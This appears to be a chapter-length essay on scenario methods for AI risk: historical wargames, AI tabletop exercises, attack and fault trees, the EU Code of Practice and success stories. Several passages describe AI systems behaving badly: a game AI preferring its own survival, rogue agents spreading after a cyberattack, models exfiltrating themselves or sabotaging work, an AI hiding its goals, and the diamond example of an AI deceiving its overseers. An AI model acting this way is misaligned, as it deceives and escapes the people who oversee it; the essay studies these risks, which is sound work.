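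In 1876 another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping most of the tables and letting an experienced umpire judge the results. Modern tabletop exercises mostly resemble this freer version. An umpire can rule on moves that no table covers, such as a treaty offer, but the outcome then depends heavily on what the umpire believes.

### Friction

In *On War*, published in 1832 after his death, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that make real action harder than planned. He wrote, "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult." He gave the example of a traveller who decides towards evening to cover two more stages of a journey, which should take four or five hours with post-horses on a good road. At the next station he finds no horses, or only poor ones. Then he meets hills and bad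 roads, night falls, and he is glad to find any lodging at all. None of these troubles is surprising by itself. An army has many more of them because any of its many members can cause a delay.

Kriegsspiel's slow messengers added some friction. A modern discussion game usually has less. If a player announces that inspectors will visit every Chinese data centre, the umpire may agree, and a minute later the inspections are under way, without anyone having to hire interpreters, obtain visas or find out why equipment isn't working. Such a game can reveal how China might respond to the inspections, but it is about as likely as a written scenario to underestimate how long they would take.

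### The Naval War College before 1941

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly simulated a war against Japan with model ships. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied there and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, said after the war that nothing in it had been a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". People often quote this as proof that wargames can predict a war.

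The historian Michael Vlahos gives a more modest account in *The Blue Sword* (1980), a study of the college between the wars. Early games featured a rapid voyage across the Pacific and a decisive battle between fleets. As officers replayed the campaign, they had to deal with the damage and shortages a fleet would suffer so far from its bases, and by the 1930s they expected a long war in which the navy would seize islands one after another. They had found a gap in the plan, much as the AI Futures Project found that its treaty needed inspection equipment. It is harder to say how far the games changed the official war plan, because planners in Washington had their own reasons to doubt that a dash to the Philippines would work.

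The games also suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air at once. Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at Newport, tested this at sea on the carrier *Langley* after he took command of the fleet's carrier aircraft in 1925. He got its crew to launch and land planes faster, and within a few years the ship was operating about 40 aircraft instead of about a dozen.

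Nimitz exaggerated, though. The Americans had not expected Japan's oxygen-fuelled torpedo, which had a far longer range than their own. At Tassafaronga in November 1942, these torpedoes sank one American cruiser and crippled three others. Replaying the games could not have revealed a weapon that neither the players nor the umpires knew about. Nimitz also said that officers had played out the war in many different ways, so some of those games were bound to resemble what happened.

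### The rehearsal for Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed the attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. By the best-known account, American bombers from the island attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, and the umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and awarded the bombers nine hits, which sank *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge of the games, reduced the hits to three, so that only *Kaga* sank. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the games. In the actual battle a month later, the Americans sank both ships and two other carriers.

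This account comes from a book that Okumiya wrote after the war with Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor. Okumiya threw the dice himself, so he was well placed to know. But in *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully compared Fuchida's version of the battle with Japanese records and showed that he was wrong about important matters, including his claim that the carriers were within minutes of launching a massive counterattack when American bombs hit them.

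Whatever his motives, Ugaki may have been right about the bombers in the game. In the actual battle on 4 June, aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without hitting any of them. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage.

A question asked during the rehearsal was more useful than the dice because it exposed a danger the fleet later faced. According to Fuchida and Okumiya, somebody asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its planes were attacking the island, and its staff had no good answer. The fleet's commander, Isoroku Yamamoto, reportedly told them to keep half their aircraft armed against ships. On the day of the battle they did so for the first few hours. Then Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, having no report of American ships, ordered those aircraft rearmed for a second attack on the island. They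 were still being rearmed when a report of American ships arrived.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a wargame that combined simulated forces with thousands of real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an unnamed enemy in the Persian Gulf. He expected Blue, the American side, to intercept his communications and strike first, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger and attacked before Blue did. His missiles and small boats sank a carrier and more than a dozen other ships in the simulation.

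The organisers restored the fleet and continued. Micah Zenko, who interviewed participants for *Red Team* (2015), reports that the organisers then required Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade Red to fire on aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red partway through. The military later acknowledged in its report that Red's freedom had been "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

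One simulated attack cannot prove that the American navy would lose to Iran, though Van Riper's story is often told as if it did. Defenders of the exercise argue that the software placed the ships too close to shore and represented their defences badly. Restoring the fleet was also reasonable, since the real troops had only a few weeks to train. The later restrictions on Red did the damage, because the exercise was also meant to test new ideas about how to fight, and it could not test them if the enemy had to cooperate. The organisers could have recorded the first defeat as a result, restarted so the troops could train, and left Red free to fight.

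Someone writing a success story for an AI treaty has the same power as those organisers. If China finds a way to cheat in the third year, the writer can rule it out in the next draft. The writer should then explain what would stop China from cheating that way in reality.

### What a game can establish

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, a professor at the Naval War College, asked what kind of knowledge games produce. He warned that they generate artefacts, which are results that come from how the game works rather than from the problem it represents, and that players may not be able to tell these from real insights. Perla recommends combining games with analysis and exercises at sea or on land, as the navy did with *Langley*.

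A single playing can show that a move is possible, or that sensible people faced with a choice may choose it. It is very little help in estimating probability, because it may produce an outcome that had only a 5 percent chance, and anyone who sees that outcome will remember it. Even four occurrences in four games are weak evidence, because an event that occurs in only 47 percent of such games will appear in all of the first four about one time in twenty. These percentages are also only for the game, and real-world chances may differ. If every player and umpire wrongly believes that spies can't steal a model's weights, that error will affect every game, even if they play a hundred.

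Researchers have recently tried to turn games into experiments by running one many times and changing a single condition. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had 580 people play out a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team could hack the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. This design can show that the change affected these players, but not whether presidents would react similarly.

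*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the researcher Elizabeth Bartels's classification of games by whether they explore how a problem works, compare conditions, look for new options or judge the players' performance. Nearly all published AI games explore a problem or look for new options, yet people often cite their results as if the games had compared conditions.

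### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors helped to create Intelligence Rising, the AI game with the fullest published record. Players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours. One turn works as follows:

1. Teams negotiate with one another.
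2. Each team picks up to two policy actions, which can be anything it is able to describe, and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep either choice secret.
3. All the teams commit themselves before they learn what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, works out all the results together, using each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.
5. The facilitator announces the public results and gives the secret ones only to the teams concerned.

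If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll partly determines whether that AI is safe. The two-action limit restores a little friction, since a government can't deal with everything at once.

The three facilitators drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Players also signed agreements and broke them in secret. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft promises not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues privately. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, and in quite a few games the side about to lose attacked the leader. Outcomes tended to be better when players paused development early enough to check that the AI was safe, though the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

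Some of these lessons were built into the rules, so they can't be treated as findings. The facilitators report that companies usually moved faster than governments could regulate them, but they had designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to startle the players, though the game's pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates.

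The attacks near the end are harder to interpret. A government facing permanent inferiority might well attack, and the players reached this idea on their own. But players also know that the game is nearly over, so they won't face retaliation. That could make them much more aggressive than a real government, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the published record. A facilitator could test this by not telling the teams which turn is the last.

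The choice of players also affected the games. Most groups knew more about AI than the general public, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Players from Europe and the United States were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, and even Americans had difficulty switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. The AI Futures Project argues that its own tabletop exercises produce stories roughly in equilibrium because each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role. But each participant follows what they believe those incentives to be, and a dozen people from the same circle may share a wrong idea of what the Chinese Communist Party wants.

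The record is also incomplete, because facilitators completed a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the patterns are therefore based on the memories of the people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this. They also say that their claims about how players' beliefs changed are impressions, and that a separate study will measure the effect.

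### Lie detectors in 2027

The games that helped the AI Futures Project write *AI 2027* have less public documentation, but one of them produced the best example of a move the authors had missed. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls a game set in the part of 2027 when AI systems run the research and think at about 50 times human speed. A player suggested using them to build a reliable lie detector for humans, and the organisers decided this was probably possible.

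The machine changed the treaty negotiations first. Advisers to both presidents had been asking how they could know the other side would comply. Now each country could question the other's whole leadership every day about whether anyone was violating the treaty or planning to. A government could cheat only if the people responsible hid the cheating from their superiors.

Then the American president began testing officials for loyalty. Many had been faking loyalty, and the crisis that followed included a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team had not been thinking about any of this beforehand.

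An author who had thought of lie detectors might still have used them only to verify the treaty, since that was the story's problem at that point. The person playing the president had other worries and used them on the cabinet. Having separate players showed that the invention fills the gap in verification but also threatens the government that has to keep the treaty.

However, if the organisers had ruled that no such machine could work, or that people could learn to beat it within a month, neither the daily questioning nor the coup would have followed. The game therefore supports the claim that reliable lie detectors could transform both diplomacy and domestic politics if AI produces them quickly, but it provides no evidence that AI will do so. The public also has only Kokotajlo's recollection of the game, without a transcript or the other players' accounts. His team considered turning one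 of its games directly into the published scenario but wrote its own story instead.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a player's view in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people sat around a table, and each 30-minute round covered a few months at the pace of *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI. Dice rolls determined its values, and it ended up preferring its own survival to humanity's good if it had to choose. One man represented everyone working on AI safety.

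Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than those a real one would make. If the humans defeat him, that does not show they could defeat a superintelligence. The umpire can compensate by granting the AI inventions that Adler could not design, but then the result depends on what the umpire thinks a superintelligence could do. Kriegsspiel did not have this problem, because one Prussian officer could play another. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project's games are probably more informative about how a president and a chief executive would treat each other than about whether they could stop a hostile AI.

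### Exercises for officials

RAND, where Kahn wrote his nuclear scenarios, runs two-hour exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. The exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict what will happen. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios within about a year.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

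Players wanted very different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they favoured a forceful reply that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. Because a government could hardly do both, they looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also realised they did not know which systems the government could shut down, or how.

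The report concludes that officials urgently need to be able to identify an attacker. This is plausible, but the organisers had hidden the attacker's identity and invited players to discuss it, so the players could be expected to find it important. The players' uncertainty about shutdowns and the conflict between the possible responses are more informative results, because neither was built into the scenario.

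The exercise also lacks an opponent. All the players are on the same side, and the second turn is the same whatever they decide in the first. The exercise resembles a stepwise scenario with two pauses for experts to react. This makes it easy to repeat but leaves out the surprises an active enemy would bring. All 50 participants played government principals; seven were current or former principals, and 33 were analysts. Smith and colleagues say they will judge which policies are best only after many more sessions, which is appropriate given the evidence.

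Later exercises repeated the format with larger or more senior groups. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer helped. The organisers report that players spent time arguing over whether they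 faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one.

Much less is public about exercises that governments hold for themselves. In April 2026 the US Army brought more than a dozen technology and security companies together to discuss AI agents that could defend its networks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) relied on what officials told reporters two days later. The officials said the Army needed such tools at once and planned to begin testing them. Several of the participating companies sell cyber defences, so the exercise is poor evidence that the Army should buy more of them.

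That July, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played through a crisis over Taiwan in a wargame run by the think tank CSIS. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), the exercise examined what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the members considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) shows that only the introductory speeches were open to the public. Without a record of the moves and rulings, outsiders can learn which dangers worried the organisers but cannot check any lesson the organisers draw.

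AI companies reportedly play such games too. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), repeating an Axios report, says leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after an AI disaster.

Some organisers now use AI models as players. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming* (2025), published by the CIA, describes games in which people play with or against characters run by language models. Such software could make it practical to play the same crisis a thousand times, which no group of officials would agree to do. But as with AI-generated scenarios, the share of games that end in a treaty would measure only how the model plays its characters.

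## Attack trees: listing every path to a goal

A player in a wargame needs only one move that beats the plan. Security engineers try to list all such moves in advance. They start with an attacker's goal, list every way to reach it, and divide each way into smaller parts until they can judge each part separately. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) is the standard account of the resulting diagram.

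### Opening a safe

Schneier's example is a burglar who wants to open a safe. The goal is at the top, and each entry below it is a way of achieving the entry it branches from. The costs are illustrative, and an asterisk marks anything that requires special equipment.

- Open the safe: $10,000
  - Pick the lock*: $30,000
  - Cut the safe open*: $10,000
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later: $100,000
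  - Learn the combination: $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it: $20,000
      - Threaten them: $60,000
      - Blackmail them: $100,000
      - Bribe them: $20,000
      - Eavesdrop on them: $60,000
        - Listen to a conversation*: $20,000
        - AND get them to say the combination in it: $40,000

Eavesdropping is an AND node because the burglar has to do both things beneath it. All the other branching points are OR nodes, where any one option is enough.

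The engineer estimates costs only for the entries with nothing beneath them, then works upwards. An AND node costs the sum of its parts, so eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest option, since the burglar needs only one. The cheapest way to learn the combination is bribery, at $20,000. Cutting the safe open costs only $10,000, so that becomes the cost of the goal at the top of the tree. Engineers can put other values on the same tree, such as whether each step is legal or how likely it is to succeed. To combine the likelihoods, they need the probability rules for chains and alternatives.

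Now suppose the burglar has no special equipment. The cheapest attack is then the $20,000 bribe. The safe's owner responds by paying the employee who knows the combination more, which raises the price of a successful bribe to $80,000. The part of the tree still open to this burglar now looks like this:

- Open the safe without special equipment: $60,000 (was $20,000)
  - Install the safe improperly: $100,000
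  - Learn the combination: $60,000 (was $20,000)
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from the employee: $60,000 (was $20,000)
      - Threaten the employee: $60,000
      - Bribe the employee: $80,000 (was $20,000)
      - Blackmail the employee: $100,000

The defence added $60,000 to the cost of bribery but only $40,000 to the cost of the burglary, because the cheapest path moved from bribes to threats. A further pay rise would not make the burglary more expensive until the owner had dealt with the threats. The employee is now more likely to be threatened, and a burglar with cutting equipment can still get in for $10,000.

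Schneier drew the same lesson from PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, even though an attacker could get at a message much more easily through the user's computer. He compared a longer key to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way around would do more good. In the earlier example, perfect security against theft similarly did little to stop China from matching the best American model, because China had other routes.

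### Who is attacking

The costs in a tree depend on the attacker. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Schneier points out that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students rarely resort to blackmail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* adds that estimates in dollars make sense for an attacker who hires other people. Hours might be a better measure for an attacker who already has the skills.

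One tree can therefore give different answers for different attackers, and a claim that a system is secure is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. *AI 2027* specifies one when it says that OpenBrain's defences could not stop a determined foreign state. The same defences might have been good enough against ordinary criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

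An attacker's abilities are much harder to estimate if the attacker is a future AI system. An engineer can ask a locksmith what it costs to pick a lock, but has nobody to ask what a superintelligence could do.

### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram to study accidents. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, and works backwards through AND and OR nodes to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards. It splits at each safety system depending on whether the system works, and each branch has a conditional probability. Every path through an event tree is a short step-by-step scenario, with the alternatives drawn beside it.

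In both diagrams the engineer has to add up the probabilities of all the important routes, because a valve fails by chance. Schneier could take the minimum cost at each OR node because a burglar looks for the cheapest way in.

The most famous early use of these methods was the Reactor Safety Study. The American Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed in 1972 to combine fault trees, more powerful computers and operating records, and to add up the probabilities of countless chains of failures. The final report came out in October 1975, and the press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

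After complaints from Congress, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the results much less certain than Rasmussen's team had claimed. The team had said its figures might be wrong by a factor of five. The reviewers thought the margin should be larger, but they could not say how much larger, or even whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had analysed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others.

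They had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If the pumps also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, they both fail about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who includes both pumps in the tree but overlooks the shared supply will underestimate the chance of losing both by a factor of about 11. Some of the study's other errors overstated the risk. For example, it didn't account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident.

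Lewis and colleagues wrote that completeness, in the mathematical sense, was "conceptually impossible" for such trees. They thought the analysts had to show with reasonable assurance that any omissions contributed little to the risk. Since 1975, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the estimate, but some of the reviewers still had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown sequences well enough to put the risk of a core melt far below the limit set by experience. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, was more confident. It argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

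In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement saying the commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or designs. Ten weeks later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Although its total was unreliable, the Reactor Safety Study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were giving these risks too little attention. The nuclear industry began to use such risk assessments after the accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). NASA had preferred qualitative methods until it lost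 the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### A car that will not start

The reviewers' worry about missing branches would matter less if readers could tell when a tree was incomplete. Three psychologists tested whether readers can in a 1978 paper, later reprinted in a collection as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012). They also describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

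They showed students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches, covering the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Some students used this version to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the six main branches. The researchers warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility.

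Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 failures in 100 to "All Other Problems". When the branches for starting, ignition and mischief were missing, the failures from those branches should have moved to that category and raised it to 46.8, but it only about doubled. Roughly 30 failures in every 100 went to the three remaining branches instead, so the battery, for instance, looked like a much bigger problem. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

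Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They presumably knew that ignition systems fail, so ignorance doesn't explain their answers. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not correct fully for what was missing.

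Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for this result. The missing causes may not come to mind, the categories may be ambiguous, or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Ambiguity would make the result less damning, since someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably count an ignition fault under "other engine problems", but it can't easily explain the result when the missing branch is mischief.

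Fischhoff and colleagues also found that dividing one branch into two made its contents seem more important, which is the unpacking effect again. Together, the two results mean that a list of routes to a disaster will make the routes it includes seem too likely and those it omits seem too unlikely.

Schneier advises an engineer to give a finished tree to someone else, who adds any attacks they think of, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. The experiment with the mechanics suggests that this is a weak check, because a reviewer who starts from a tidy diagram tends to accept its boundaries. The check would probably be stronger if the reviewer drew a separate tree before seeing the first one. If the two people find largely different routes, they have likely both missed others.

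### Risk scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

AI companies now have a regulatory reason to make such lists. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, and companies can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

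A company that signs this chapter agrees to the following steps, among others:

1. It identifies the "systemic risks" from its model. These always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Under Measure 2.2, it develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk.
3. Under Measure 3.3, it models each risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", building on the scenarios.
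4. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

The wording leaves companies a lot of freedom. The word "appropriate" also covers the number of scenarios and their level of detail, and Measure 2.2 does not require them to take a particular form, such as a tree or a dated story. The estimate in the fourth step can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". So two companies could follow the same measures and produce documents that nobody could usefully compare.

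The scenarios affect how a company later tests its model. When it tests for dangerous abilities, the testers have to be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people who misuse it in the relevant scenario. A company can also skip some outside testing if its new model is no riskier than an earlier one, and one condition is that it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. If the company's list is missing a branch, the company could therefore skip a test that might have revealed it. The chapter reduces this danger by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which don't depend on anyone having written the right scenario.

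The chapter also requires a threat model under Measure 6.1, in which the company says which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop. The protections against insiders cover AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work.

### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime

The most detailed published attempt to turn such scenarios into numbers covers nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. In each of their models, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

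expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3 percent, the expected harm triples to $30 million.

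Murray's team considered building full attack trees but decided against it. A tree that describes one network may not represent a wider group, such as small businesses. There is little data about specific networks, and experts might have had to supply an impossible number of estimates. Instead, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad "tactics". The team selected the tactics each attack requires and treated the attack as a chain that fails if any one tactic fails. Experts estimated each tactic's chance of success, assuming the previous one had succeeded.

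Besides AND and OR, the team used a rule called CHOICE for tactics that could succeed by any of several methods when the attacker can try only one. If two independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try both succeeds 51 percent of the time (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09), while one who must choose succeeds 30 percent of the time. Likewise, a government with three possible routes to a rival's technology is less likely to succeed if it has the staff to pursue only one.

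For its model of small-business extortion, the team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They estimated how each of ten factors would change if AI could solve tasks at five increasing levels of difficulty, taken from two standard tests of hacking skill. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. Because this took so long, the team used a language model for the other scenarios and prompted it to answer as five different experts. Where both methods were used, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the two methods' estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

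In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI available in late 2025 than without AI. The team had included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, which makes this result less informative. The team also favoured attacks that had been common in the past, so new kinds of attack were unlikely to be included. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

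The figures also go out of date quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a shift, in less than a year, from AI that assists individual criminals to AI agents that carry out multi-stage attacks themselves. After such a shift, the number of attackers may be a much poorer predictor of the number of attacks. No one can yet check the totals against experience the way Lewis and colleagues could with several hundred reactor-years of operation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, acknowledges that very little data exists on harm directly traceable to AI.

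The team's best reason for publishing numbers anyway is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith and Soares got the same benefit from giving a figure for each premise. An expert who thinks Murray's totals are too high can say whether the problem is the number of attackers or the damage they do, but can't do the same for a risk that a company has rated "moderate".

### What trees and stories each leave out

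The treaty in *AI 2040* shows the advantage of a tree. If an engineer wrote "train a banned model in secret" at the top, one branch would be using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors fail to trace. Another would be misusing chips that the government had declared for some other purpose, and a third would be using an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Listing all three makes it obvious that tracing those untraced chips would leave two branches open. A story would follow one branch, so its readers might never think of the others.

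But an attack tree has no dates. An engineer could put the treaty and its inspection equipment under the same AND node and never notice that work on the equipment has to start first.

An attack tree also doesn't show how people react. An employee threatened by thugs may call the police, and the owner may change the combination. Engineers can redraw the tree after each move, as in the example of the pay rise, but if they keep doing so, they are writing a scenario or playing a wargame. Murray and colleagues' models likewise leave out how defenders might adapt as attackers improve.

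A tree also includes only what helps someone reach the goal at the top. In a tree for verifying a treaty, the lie detector from Kokotajlo's game would have been an excellent branch, but the coup it led to would not have appeared because it didn't help anyone verify the treaty.

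## Writing success stories to test optimistic plans

An attack tree lists the ways a plan can fail, but a plan also needs an explanation of how it is supposed to work. A success story gives that explanation as a step-by-step scenario in which a plan for safe AI succeeds. The purpose is to find out what the plan depends on.

Optimistic claims about AI can be as vague as alarming ones. A common one is that companies will use AI to make AI safe. To test it, a writer sets out who does what and when, and marks each place where the story needs luck or the answer to an unsolved problem. With invented dates, the result might look like this:

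- Month 0: A company trains a model that can do the work of its best safety researchers.
- Month 1: The company sets 100,000 copies to work on alignment. *Unsolved problem:* nobody can confirm that the copies are trying to help.
- Month 3: The copies propose a new training method, and the company's researchers spend two weeks checking it. *Unsolved problem:* they can't reliably tell a sound method from a persuasive one.
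- Month 4: The company delays its next model so that it can use the method. *Luck:* no rival is close enough to overtake it.
- Month 7: The next model is safe. *Luck:* the method worked the first time.

The one-sentence claim mentions none of these conditions. It helps to mark steps that need luck separately from unsolved problems, because researchers can work on an unsolved problem, while a step that needs luck calls for a different plan. For example, if the law made every company wait, month 4 would no longer depend on how far behind the rivals were. Month 7 is harder to repair. Kokotajlo argues in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that developers can't just correct failures as they appear, because an AI clever enough to know that it has the wrong goals might hide those goals until it no longer needs to.

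### Earlier versions of the test

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, described how he tests alignment techniques by looking for failure instead. He proposes a technique, then searches for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately works against its users. If he finds one, he changes or drops the technique and starts again.

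*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report he wrote later that year with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gives a good example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch through a camera. They want the AI to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there, so they reward it for correct answers in cases where they already know the truth. In the failure story, the AI learns to give whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe, which earns full reward in training. Then a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the AI reports that the diamond is safe.

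One story like this is enough to reject the technique, because Christiano wanted techniques that work in every plausible case. A success story can't show that the technique meets that standard, because it covers only one case. Even if the owners could truthfully describe a thousand days on which the AI gave the right answer, the technique would still fail on the day the thief takes the diamond.

This standard suits a training method for very capable AI, because the AI might find the one exception its developers missed, but it is too strict for a treaty. Anyone can write a plausible story in which a given treaty collapses, so a failure story counts against a treaty only in proportion to how likely it is. The alternatives may also fail more often than the treaty would.

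In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, asked developers to write a small success story, which he called a training story, for each model they train. It states what sort of algorithm the developers hope the model will learn, and why they expect training to produce that algorithm instead of another. For example, developers training a program to tell cats from dogs might hope that it learns to recognise ears and muzzles. But if most of the cats in the training photographs are on sofas and most of the dogs are on grass, the program could score just as well by recognising sofas. Writing down why they expect training to favour ears and muzzles could help the developers notice this problem.

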